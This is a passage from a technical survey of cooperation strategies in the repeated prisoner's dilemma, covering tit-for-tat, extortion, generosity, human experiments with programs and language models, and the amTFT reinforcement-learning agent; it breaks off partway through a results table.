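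Cooperation therefore needed strict retaliation to take hold in this model, though strict retaliation itself did not last. "So it's good to have police but not to be police!" Sigmund told Discover. The researchers found the effect partly by luck, because Nowak's first random number generator was biased and produced tit-for-tat too often. When Nowak corrected the bias, cooperation disappeared.

The end state is also not always stable. The lecture notes describe a rerun with 225 evenly spaced strategies, in which increasingly forgiving versions replaced one another until forgiveness reached the limit of one third. If the available strategy closest to that limit is slightly too forgiving, constant defectors can invade again. Tit-for-tat then displaces them, generous strategies displace tit-for-tat, and the cycle repeats. With other payoffs or a small rate of mutation, several strategies may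 coexist, or tit-for-tat may fail to suppress the defectors at all.

Tit-for-tat plays a smaller role in later work. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, Imhof and Nowak (2010) modelled a finite population in which chance affects which strategies survive and new strategies can appear anywhere in the range of possibilities. They removed one strategy at a time to see how the outcome changed, and found that tit-for-tat was only a weak catalyst for cooperation. The 1992 population could move from defection to cooperation only through the strategies it started with. A steady supply of new strategies provides other routes, which probably explains much of the difference.

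### Is tit-for-tat an equilibrium?

Tit-for-tat against itself is a Nash equilibrium for patient players. With the usual payoffs, neither player can gain by switching strategy alone once w reaches 2/3.

Game theorists often apply a stricter test, subgame perfection. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if neither player can gain by deviating after any possible history, including histories that would never arise if both followed the strategies. Tit-for-tat fails this test. Suppose Bob has just defected while Alice cooperated, and both will otherwise follow tit-for-tat. If Alice retaliates, she earns 5 and 0 alternately. If she forgives the defection, both return to cooperation and she earns 3 every round. At w = 0.9, retaliation is worth about 26 points and forgiveness 30, so she does better by departing from tit-for-tat.

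The conditions for subgame perfection contradict one another. After joint cooperation, a player prefers to keep cooperating only if

R(1 + w) ≥ T + wS, or w ≥ 2/3

After joint defection, tit-for-tat tells both players to go on defecting. A player prefers this to offering one round of cooperation only if

P(1 + w) ≥ S + wT, or w ≤ 1/4

No value of w satisfies both. Some other payoffs allow a solution, but only at one value of w. Tit-for-tat can therefore be an equilibrium, but it is generally not a subgame perfect one. Grim trigger is a subgame perfect equilibrium once w reaches 1/2, because after a defection each player expects the other to defect forever and can do no better than defect too.

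Which test matters depends on whether the agent can change its strategy. A program with tit-for-tat fixed in its code will retaliate even when forgiving would earn it more, so its partner has to take the threat seriously. An agent that keeps learning for its own reward may find that retaliating lowers that reward and gradually stop, which would weaken its partner's incentive to cooperate.

Being an equilibrium is a weak recommendation for a strategy. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both get at least P. Constant defection on both sides is one such equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy can also be gradually replaced in a population. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, point out that when everyone plays tit-for-tat without errors, unconditional cooperators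 earn exactly as much. Unconditional cooperators can then spread by chance until there are enough of them for constant defectors to exploit and invade. In such models, cooperation tends to rise and fall in cycles.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes without any randomness. If Alice and Bob both use it and Alice defects by accident, she gets 5, a good payoff, so she defects again. Bob gets 0, so he switches to defection. Both then get 1, a bad payoff, so they return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. With 1% errors, two such players average about 2.95, almost as much as generous tit-for-tat.

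Hilbe and colleagues describe win-stay, lose-shift as the only memory-one strategy that keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation, punishes a defection for at least one round, and restores cooperation with a copy of itself after at most one round of punishment. It also exploits unconditional cooperators, because after one accidental defection it receives the highest payoff, 5, and keeps defecting until another accident occurs. This is undesirable in an agent meant to treat partners fairly, but in a population it stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and making it easier for defectors to invade.

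Its weakness is the way it treats constant defectors. It offers them cooperation every second round, so they get 5 and 1 in turn. For cooperation to be the better reply, two rounds of it must be worth more than one round of exploitation and one of joint defection:

2R > T + P

The usual payoffs just miss this condition, since both sides equal 6. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a constant defector averages 3 points a round, the same as a cooperator. When later rounds count for less, the defector comes out ahead because it earns the 5 first. At w = 0.9 its total is about 31 points, against 30 for cooperating. Lowering T from 5 to 4.5 would make win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium once w reaches 0.75. Results about this strategy can therefore depend on a small change in the payoffs, and experiments that use only 5, 3, 1 and 0 test it where it narrowly fails to be an equilibrium.

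Evolutionary simulations have still often favoured win-stay, lose-shift. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, reported that it was unexpectedly successful when strategies could respond to both players' previous moves. Yi, Baek and Choi (2017), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, likewise describe it as overtaking generous tit-for-tat in evolution. Which strategy wins seems to depend on what the strategies can remember. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) found that when cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly, generous tit-for-tat did best among strategies that saw only the partner's last move, and win-stay, lose-shift did best among those that also saw their own.

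### Extortion

For three decades, researchers mostly looked for strategies that made cooperation stable on equal terms. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, introduced extortion strategies, which secure the partner's cooperation on unequal terms. These belong to a wider family that they called zero-determinant strategies. A player using one of these strategies forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does.

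In one of their examples, Alice cooperates with the following probabilities:

| After both cooperated | After only Bob defected | After only Alice defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

A short argument, which Hilbe and colleagues credit to the mathematician Ethan Akin, explains why this works. Over a long game, Alice must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back. Let a, b and c be the fractions of rounds in which both cooperate, only Bob defects and only Alice defects. She stops cooperating with probability 2/13 after the first outcome and 1/2 after the second. She resumes with probability 7/26 after the third, and never resumes after joint defection. The switches balance when

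(2/13)a + (1/2)b = (7/26)c, or 4a + 13b = 7c

Each player's surplus is their average score minus the 1 point that joint defection gives. Alice's surplus is 2a − b + 4c and Bob's is 2a + 4b − c. Subtracting three times Bob's surplus from Alice's leaves −4a − 13b + 7c. This is zero because of the balance of switches, so Alice's surplus is always three times Bob's.

Bob can raise his score only by raising Alice's three times as much. If he always defects, both end up with 1 point per round. If he always cooperates, Alice still defects in 4 rounds out of 11, and she averages about 3.73 points per round while he averages about 1.91. Bob earns less than he would under mutual cooperation, but always cooperating is still his best response to this strategy. Tit-for-tat is the fair member of the same family, in which both players' surpluses are equal.

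A partner that improves its own score in small steps, without considering why its opponent plays as it does, tends to give in to extortion. Press and Dyson tested this with a strategy that claims five times the partner's surplus. In all ten runs they show, the learning partner ended up cooperating fully, and the extortioner scored 3.94 points to the partner's 1.59. They did not prove that this must happen. Because the partner is a naive learner, extortion could also arise as a stage in training when one agent adapts more readily than the other.

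Extortion works less well on a partner who understands it, because that partner may refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer, even though refusing lowers both players' payoffs. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes an unequal split and the other can reject it. Refusal can't win a better offer if the extortioner can't change strategy, which gives a fixed program an advantage over a player known to be flexible. Two extortioners gain nothing from each other, because each demands the larger surplus and the only outcome that satisfies both is joint defection.

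Press and Dyson also proved that remembering more doesn't help a player against a memory-one opponent in an indefinitely repeated game. For every long-memory strategy, some memory-one strategy produces the same average scores against that opponent, so Bob can't escape the three-to-one split by remembering more of Alice's past moves.

### Generosity in populations

An extortioner outscores its partner, but in a population it also meets other extortioners. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied populations in which players copy strategies that earn more, in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In all but very small populations, extortion gave way to a different group of zero-determinant strategies, which they call generous.

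A generous strategy measures surpluses from the top instead of the bottom. If both players cooperate, both get R. If the partner falls short of R, the generous player falls short by more, in a fixed proportion:

R − partner's score = χ × (R − own score), with χ between 0 and 1

The partner can therefore raise its score only by moving both players towards full cooperation. The generous player accepts the larger loss when cooperation fails, but in a large population that loss must be less than twice its partner's (χ must be above one half). Stewart and Plotkin proved that, when payoffs only weakly affect who copies whom, no other strategy can replace a generous strategy within this limit more often than chance would allow.

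Strict tit-for-tat (χ = 1) and generous tit-for-tat at its maximum forgiveness (χ = 0) are the two limits of the family, and neither is in the robust group. At χ = 0 the partner gets R whatever it does, so it has no reason to cooperate. This is a further argument for setting forgiveness below the maximum.

Stewart and Plotkin then simulated a population in which any memory-one strategy could arise. Unless the population was very small, it spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as it would have by chance. They also found a strategy that could displace win-stay, lose-shift, although strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift did well too. The leading strategy depended on population size, mutation rate and the available strategies, so it is hard to name one winner from the evolutionary literature. However, extortion and constant defection lose in most large populations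 where cooperation is profitable enough.

Small populations differ because a player competes mainly with its own partner. In a population of two, a player does better by earning 1.1 points while its partner earns 1 than by earning 3 when its partner also earns 3. A developer who trains a pair of agents and keeps whichever scores higher would create the same incentive.

### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues sort the best-known strategies by what they guarantee. A *partner* strategy earns R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, against a copy of itself. It never lets the other player earn more than R, and the other player can earn R only if the partner does too. A *rival* strategy never earns less than the other player. Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and grim trigger are partners when future rounds carry enough weight. Constant defection and the extortion strategies are rivals. Unconditional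 cooperation and tit-for-two-tats are neither.

A strategy can't be both a partner and a rival in any game with a limited expected length, because a partner is never the first to defect and a rival is never the first to cooperate. Tit-for-tat is both only in an endless game in which the first round carries no weight. In other games, its opening cooperation can leave it slightly behind a defector, by 5 points.

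For memory-one strategies, two inequalities are enough to identify a partner. Consider a strategy that starts by cooperating and always cooperates after joint cooperation. Let f be its chance of cooperating after the partner's lone defection, g its chance after its own lone defection, and h its chance after joint defection. With the usual payoffs and a very long game, the conditions of Hilbe and colleagues reduce to

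h < 1 − f  and  g < 1.5 × (1 − f)

Under both conditions, the more readily a strategy forgives a lone defection, the less readily it may cooperate elsewhere. For generous tit-for-tat, f and h both equal q and g is 1, which gives the earlier limits of 1/2 and 1/3 on q. Win-stay, lose-shift has h = 1 and f = 0, so it again just fails to qualify.

This test can also check trained strategies. The memory-one strategy that Harper and colleagues trained for tournaments has f = 0.52, g = 0 and h = 0.12, so it passes easily. Partners can't exploit its leniency because it rarely cooperates after joint defection and never after defecting alone.

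This strategy meets the partner conditions but recovers slowly from mistakes, which the conditions assume never happen. If one of two copies defects by accident, it keeps defecting until the other defects too, and they return to joint cooperation only when both happen to cooperate in the same round after a joint defection. With these probabilities, that takes about 100 rounds on average, compared with 3 for generous tit-for-tat at its maximum forgiveness and 2 for win-stay, lose-shift. A designer therefore needs to check recovery separately.

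Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations to see whether partners or rivals evolve. Partners did well when cooperation brought high benefits, populations were large, games were long and errors were rare. Rivals did well when populations were small or games were short, and populations of rivals mostly defected.

### Longer memory

Strategies that remember more than one round are harder to analyse because the number of possible strategies grows quickly with each additional round remembered. There are 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round and more than 65,000 that remember two. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe made the problem manageable by considering only strategies that respond to the partner's last few moves and ignore their own.

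In the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. With a memory of two rounds, a partner strategy must always cooperate if the other player cooperated in both, and cooperate with probability at most 1 − c/b if the other player defected in both. If the other player cooperated once and defected once, the probability of cooperating can depend on the order, but its average over the two orders must be at most 1 − c/(2b). When b is 3 and c is 1, these limits are 2/3 and 5/6.

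Tit-for-two-tats fails on the last condition because it always cooperates when its opponent has defected in only one of the last two rounds, whichever round that was. A player can exploit it by defecting every other round. Entrants to Axelrod's second tournament did this, according to Discover, and tit-for-two-tats finished 24th.

A simpler rule applies to strategies that only count a partner's defections over the last n rounds. Each defection must lower the strategy's maximum chance of cooperating by c/(nb). This rule directly generalises generous tit-for-tat to agents that judge a partner on a longer record, and it holds even against partners with longer memories.

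In evolutionary simulations with memories of one, two and three rounds, however, Glynatsi and colleagues found that longer memory raised cooperation only when strategies could respond to the order of the partner's moves, not when they could only count them. This is consistent with Press and Dyson's result, which concerns one player's score against a fixed memory-one opponent. In an evolving population, a strategy's success also depends on how it does against copies of itself, and extra memory can help there.

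Longer memory can allow a strategy to be both a partner and a rival. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) reports a supercomputer search through memory-three strategies for games without discounting, which found that a tiny fraction were both. Strategies in this group resist replacement in populations of any size, unlike most of the others discussed here, and one of them, CAPRI, can be written as a short set of plain-language instructions. Learning algorithms have also begun to produce candidates. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) describes memory-two bilateral reciprocity, a strategy with a two-round memory that did well both in pairs and in evolving populations.

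### What the models leave out

Most of these results allow a player to choose the wrong move by mistake but assume that both players see every move correctly. If a player misreads the partner's move, the two players have different records of the past. Either kind of error leads two tit-for-tat players to alternate between cooperation and defection, but longer-memory strategies that depend on a shared history may be more vulnerable to misreading. An agent that has to infer cooperation from movements on a grid will misread some moves, and these errors may cluster in certain situations instead of occurring independently at a fixed rate.

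The exact limits on forgiveness also require known payoffs. The limit of one third comes from payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a designer can't calculate the limit without knowing how much a defection reduces the partner's payoff. In these models, players also move simultaneously and have only two choices. Hilbe and colleagues report that when players can choose among several levels of contribution, partner strategies can still support full cooperation, but evolving populations may settle on contributing only part of what they could. Reciprocity between agents that can help a little or a lot may therefore keep them at partial cooperation.

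Evolution in these models is also a particular way of learning. A player copies a whole strategy from someone who earns more, and new strategies appear at random, often very unlike the old ones. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually changes its policy a little at a time in response to its own rewards. It has no population to copy from unless a designer supplies one. The equilibrium results don't depend on how a player arrived at its strategy, so they still apply to trained policies. The evolutionary results may not carry over. For example, small adjustments may never reach a strategy that spreads easily by imitation.

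## Laboratory experiments: what people play, with each other and with machines

The models in the previous section assume partners who play a best reply, copy whoever earns more, or improve their own score in small steps. People don't reliably do any of these, so an agent that will deal with people needs a strategy that works against what they actually play. Economists have studied how people play repeated games by paying them for the points they earn.

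### Defectors and reciprocators

Experimenters usually let chance decide after each round whether the game goes on, so nobody knows which round is the last. The probability of another round then takes the place of w. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, elicited people's strategies as well as their moves. Three simple strategies made up the majority: always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

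Most experiments record only moves, so researchers have to infer the strategies. They list candidate strategies, calculate how likely each person's choices would be under each one, allowing for occasional mistakes, and find the mix that best fits everyone's choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette checked this method against strategies they had elicited and found that it recovers them fairly well. It works worst where cooperation succeeds, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves until somebody defects.

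Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, applied the method to an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, which varied the reward for joint cooperation and the chance of another round. These are their estimates for players who already had some experience of the game:

| Reward for joint cooperation | Chance of another round | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
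|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 91% | 7% | 0% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 76% | 6% | 0% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 49% | 24% | 0% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 66% | 23% | 0% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 11% | 21% | 4% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0% | 55% | 20% |

At the middle reward, raising the chance of another round from 1/2 to 3/4 cut the share of players who always defected from 76% to 11%. Most of the remaining players in the 3/4 treatment used close variants of tit-for-tat that punish for two rounds or wait for two defections before punishing. The low figures for grim trigger may partly reflect the short games, which averaged two or four rounds and left little chance to see whether a player forgives.

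Cooperation doesn't become common as soon as it is an equilibrium. In games without errors, a better predictor is whether tit-for-tat beats constant defection for a player who thinks the partner equally likely to be using either. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, adding up each strategy's total against the two possible partners gives the condition

(3 + w)/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + (1 + w)/(1 − w), or w ≥ 0.6

Grim trigger is an equilibrium when w, the probability of another round, is 0.5. When w is slightly above that, cooperation can be sustained, but it is a poor choice for a player who thinks the partner is as likely to defect as to reciprocate. As w rises, the player needs less confidence in the partner. At w = 0.8, a one-in-seven chance that the partner reciprocates is enough. An agent can therefore get more cooperation by changing what people expect of it, even if its strategy stays the same.

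### Play with errors

Fudenberg and colleagues ran their own experiment with 384 people at Harvard, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one chosen move in eight. People learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw their partner's move only after any reversal, so they couldn't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

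Errors made people much more lenient. When the benefit of cooperation was highest and there were no errors, people who had been cooperating steadily kept cooperating after 42% of their partners' first defections. They did so after 77% when one move in sixteen was an error, and 66% when one in eight was. Errors also made people more likely to return to cooperation after they had started to retaliate. They returned 19% of the time without errors, 47% at the lower error rate and 32% at the higher. Many said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error.

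Only 4% of players used strict tit-for-tat at the lower error rate, while 24% waited for two defections in a row before retaliating and 42% waited for three. Generous tit-for-tat would produce similar leniency by chance, but when Fudenberg and colleagues added it to the candidate strategies, most of the leniency still fitted strategies based on several past rounds. People seem to count defections rather than forgive them at random.

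The researchers found no sign in any treatment that people used win-stay, lose-shift, although they had chosen the payoffs at the highest benefit to make it an equilibrium. They had suspected that people would find it unnatural to cooperate just after both players had defected. The strategy would also have earned little. The next table gives the researchers' estimates of what several strategies would earn per game against the mix of people in each treatment, with one move in eight reversed.

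| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 5 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Grim trigger | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 25.4 |
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

At a benefit of 3, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and it earned the most. In the other treatments, the best strategy that people used was always a lenient one, but tit-for-tat came within 4% of its earnings each time. This is surprising because tit-for-tat does very badly against a copy of itself when there are errors. It probably did well here because most of these people were lenient and didn't retaliate when it did. A designer whose agent meets only people would gain little by making tit-for-tat more lenient. Leniency matters much more if the agent may also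 meet copies of itself.

Players could also have exploited leniency, as some programs exploited tit-for-two-tats in Axelrod's second tournament. At benefits of 5 and 8, defecting once at the start and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy in use, but hardly anyone tried it. People who have years to study an agent, or software to help them, may be more likely to exploit its leniency.

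Even at the highest benefit, 16% of players defected in more than 85% of all rounds, so they had little chance to discover that cooperating would have earned them more. Meeting a partner who opened with cooperation didn't make these players more likely to open that way in their next game. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 and found a significant effect in the original direction, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

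### Extortionate and generous programs

Press and Dyson's simulated learner gave in to extortion, since cooperating was the only way to raise its own score. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people do the same. Sixty biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 in units of ten cents. The stronger program of each kind cooperated with these probabilities:

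| Program | First round | After both cooperated | After only the person defected | After only the program defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0% | 69% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Strong generosity | 100% | 100% | 18% | 100% | 36% |

Both programs reward cooperation at the same rate, with the person earning a third of a cent more for each extra cent the program earns. They differ in their baseline payoff, which is the payoff from joint defection for the extortioner and from joint cooperation for the generous program.

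Every extortion program outscored its human partners on average, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortion programs. People cooperated in 68% of rounds with generous programs and in 34% with extortion programs. Cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, while cooperation with extortion programs barely changed. By the end, a third of the people facing an extortion program were refusing to cooperate at all.

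Refusing to cooperate with the strong extortioner cost people money. Someone who always cooperated could expect about 19 cents a round, and the program would then have made about 37, but people averaged about 13 cents and the program 19. Slow learning can't easily explain this, because people learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as random and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. A designer who trains an agent only against simulated learners could easily conclude that extortion works, and then find that people refuse to cooperate with it.

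People may put up with extortion when they have less power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could have another replaced. Those who used this position to extort earned 27 cents a round, compared with 22 for those who didn't. The extortioner's incentives matter too. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes games between people in which extortioners earned less than generous players until the experimenters added a €10 bonus for competitiveness. Partners kept punishing the extortioners by defecting, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. A company that deploys agents may well have a reason to care about relative gains, as well as customers with few alternatives.

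### Messages

Axelrod's fourth property, clarity, depends on the partner working out the agent's rule from its moves. That takes time, and a person may give up before then. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tried letting the agent explain itself.

"Cooperating with machines" first compared 25 algorithms across the full range of two-player games with two choices each. Generous tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in the other games. The best performer was S++, a learning algorithm that chooses from a set of ready-made strategies. Some of these strategies propose a division of the gains and punish a partner who deviates from it until the deviation is no longer profitable. S++ estimates what it can expect to earn, picks a strategy that could reach that level, follows it for several rounds, and revises the estimate based on the result.

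S++ soon learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but with people it reached joint cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other either. The researchers then built S#, which is S++ with the ability to send and interpret messages from a fixed list. Before a round it could propose a plan and threaten to punish departures from it. Later it could praise the partner, complain, announce that it was punishing, or say that it had forgiven. S# based each message on the strategy it was following at the time, so the messages generally matched its moves.

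In the final study, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the rate of joint cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. People cooperated with S# about as often as with each other, with or without messages, but neither pairing cooperated much without them. Two copies of S# cooperated more often than either pairing. People were more likely than S# to break off cooperation after it had begun, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises.

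This is good evidence that messages help, but the agent's clarity may not account for the whole effect, because people could send messages too and S# used them to choose its strategy. In another game, however, an early version of S# that sent messages but ignored replies also earned substantially more with people than it did without messages.

### When people know the partner is a machine

Hilbe and colleagues did not tell their participants that they were playing a program, and Crandall and colleagues hid the partner's identity. Many agents now in use have to identify themselves or are obviously machines. In Anwar and Georgalos (2026), *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people played seven games, some with another person and the rest with the language model GPT-5.2, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. In three treatments,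 partners could chat freely, either once before each game or before every round.

| Partner and chat | Person's cooperation rate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 40% | 9% | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat per game | 84% | 2% | 8% | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 85% | 6% | 0% | 12% | 40% |
| Person, chat every round | 76% | 5% | 40% | 28% | 15% |

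The treatment without chat comes closest here to testing tit-for-tat on people who know they face a machine. The model cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, and tit-for-tat described its play best. At these payoffs, a person who thought there was at least a 27% chance of meeting a reciprocator should have cooperated. Yet people cooperated in only about half the rounds, and when cooperation broke down, they had almost always defected first. They learned something, since joint cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. But games averaged only about four rounds, and a single conversation raised cooperation more than several games' experience of the model's behaviour did.

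People may not have needed to hear the rule. The model often spelled out how it would respond to a defection, whereas people talking to each other almost never did. Their typical message was two words long, and they still cooperated 76% of the time, so a simple assurance may account for most of the effect. Across the chats with the model, players followed through on 94% to 98% of conditional promises to cooperate but on only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine the people's messages with the model's, so they don't show which of them failed to carry out their threats.

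Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The estimates support this only weakly. The fall in tit-for-tat is clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation is just short of statistical significance. The two strategies differ only after a partner defects, and only 16% of rounds in the chat-every-round treatment with the AI came after a defection. Because the AI hardly ever defected first, people had little opportunity to show how they would respond.

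Earlier studies found a "machine penalty". In one-off games without communication, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Anwar and Georgalos found no such penalty once people could talk. The 8-point gap favoured the AI and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. They can't say whether the penalty exists without talk, because they had no pairs of people play without chat. The comparison with human partners is also imperfect because those sessions took place at another university and gave people 40 seconds to chat, rather than the 120 they had with the model. The sessions without chat were at that university too, but the change of campus is unlikely to explain a 35-point difference.

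Participants in these experiments earned about £15, €18 to €27, or $22 for a session. That is enough to hold their attention, but someone negotiating a salary through an agent has far more to gain from a well-timed defection, and more reason to punish one. Each move was also easy to interpret, since almost all the games offered two labelled choices and showed the result at once. Crandall and colleagues' Block Game was an exception. Two players took turns picking from nine shared blocks, and cooperating meant alternating who got the most valuable set each round. The agent couldn't spell out every move of such a plan in a way people would follow, so it used phrases such as "Let's cooperate" and relied on its partner to work out the rest.

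## Agents built to switch between cooperating and defecting

In a Markov game, an agent has to learn what cooperating and defecting look like before it can reciprocate. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that does this, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). It learns one policy for cooperating and another for defecting, and chooses between them using a hand-written rule. The agent can practise the game beforehand, but it then plays an unknown partner only once, so it has to do all its switching within that game.

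### Two policies and a running debit

The cooperative and defecting policies are both trained through self-play, but with different rewards. For the defecting policy, two copies train together and each receives its own reward. This is ordinary self-play, which usually fails to find cooperation and so tends to produce the defection wanted here. For the cooperative policy, each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards. This training is more dependable because copies with a shared reward learn like one agent controlling both players.

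In the real game, the agent starts with its cooperative policy. After each step, it estimates how much the partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy. The estimate uses a Q function, which gives the total discounted reward a player can expect after taking a particular action, if both players then follow given policies. Here both follow the cooperative ones. If the partner takes action a in state s, where the cooperative policy would have taken a*, its gain is

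d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*)

where Q is the partner's expected reward. The agent adds each d to a running total, the debit, and keeps cooperating while the debit is below a threshold. Once the debit passes the threshold, the agent resets it to zero, follows the defecting policy for k steps and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that

V(both cooperate) − V(both defect for k steps, then cooperate) > α × debit

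where V is the partner's expected reward from that point on and α is a number above 1. In other words, the punishment must cost the partner more than it gained.

The debit handles an ambiguous step in Coins, where a partner moving left might be heading for its own coin or the agent's. That step adds almost nothing to the debit because the Q function calculates the expected return if the partner cooperates from the next step on. If the partner then takes the agent's coin, that move adds about a point.

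The agent usually estimates d by simulating many copies of the game, half starting with the partner's actual action and half with the recommended one, and comparing the partner's average rewards. This is slow and requires a working model of the game. A neural network can supply the Q values instead, but its small errors build up in a running total. In Coins, cooperative policies also never take the partner's coins, so their games provide no training data on the moves the network most needs to evaluate. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a network to work there by giving it extra training that included defecting and random moves, though simulation still worked better.

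The debit also serves as the agent's memory of its partner's behaviour. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that one bit of memory is enough for a reciprocator playing grim trigger or tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### The rule in the prisoner's dilemma

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, w = 0.9, α = 1.5 and a threshold of 1, a partner who defects gets 5 points instead of 3. This makes d equal to 2, which is above the threshold, so the agent starts punishing in the next round. The partner loses 2 points in one round of joint defection compared with joint cooperation, and 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points over two rounds. The loss must exceed 1.5 × 2 = 3, so k is 2. Over the three rounds, the partner earns 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 6.71 points by cheating, compared with 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13 by cooperating.

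Ordinary tit-for-tat needs only one round of retaliation here, because the partner must cooperate and earn nothing during that round before tit-for-tat will cooperate again. amTFT goes back to cooperating after k steps whatever the partner does. The partner can therefore defect while it waits, and it would lose only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points from one round of joint defection, less than the 2 it gained. Lerer and Peysakhovich compare this automatic return to win-stay, lose-shift.

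It also means that a constant defector can exploit the agent again after every punishment. In this example, the defector earns 5, 1 and 1 every three rounds, an average of 2.33, so it would still do better to cooperate. But amTFT falls another 5 points behind each time, whereas tit-for-tat never falls more than 5 points behind. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment to make later ones longer.

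### What the guarantee requires

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under certain conditions, a partner who knows everything about the agent does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. Let d* be the most a partner can gain from a single departure in any state, and let δ be the discount factor, which plays the role of w. The main condition is that in every state

V(both cooperate) − V(both defect) > d*/δ

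The condition divides by δ because the punishment starts one step after the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, d* is 2 and joint cooperation is worth 2/(1 − w) more than joint defection, so the condition holds when w is above 1/2. Grim trigger has the same limit, as expected, because amTFT can punish for as long as necessary.

The proof needs to consider only one departure at a time, since a standard result says that if no single departure pays, no longer plan of cheating does either. It also relies on three assumptions:

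- The agent knows the policies and Q functions exactly, and it punishes any gain at all. The working version only approximates them, so it needs a threshold to avoid punishing its own errors. The threshold lets the partner keep small gains.
- During a punishment, the partner can do no better than follow its own defecting policy. If it could, the punishment might cost it less than the agent calculated.
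- All cooperative policies are compatible, so that any pair of them gives the highest joint reward and divides it the same way.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet when different people design the two agents.

### Scores in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins and in the Pong Player's Dilemma, a variant of the Atari game Pong. When a player scores in this variant, that player gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so the best joint result comes from rallying without scoring. The agents learned this game from the pixels on the screen. Agents trained selfishly grabbed every coin and tried to win every rally, while those trained on the sum of both players' rewards left each other's coins alone and hit the ball gently back and forth.

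The researchers scored each strategy on three measures, which stand in for Axelrod's idea of a good strategy:

- **SelfMatch** is the strategy's average score against another player using the same strategy.
- **Safety** is its score against a constant defector, minus what one defector earns against another. A negative number means that the defector exploits it.
- **IncentC** is how much more its partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting. A positive number means that cooperation pays.

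The comparison included a version of grim trigger that defects forever once its partner takes any action that the cooperative policy would not have taken.

| Strategy | Coins: SelfMatch | Coins: Safety | Coins: IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
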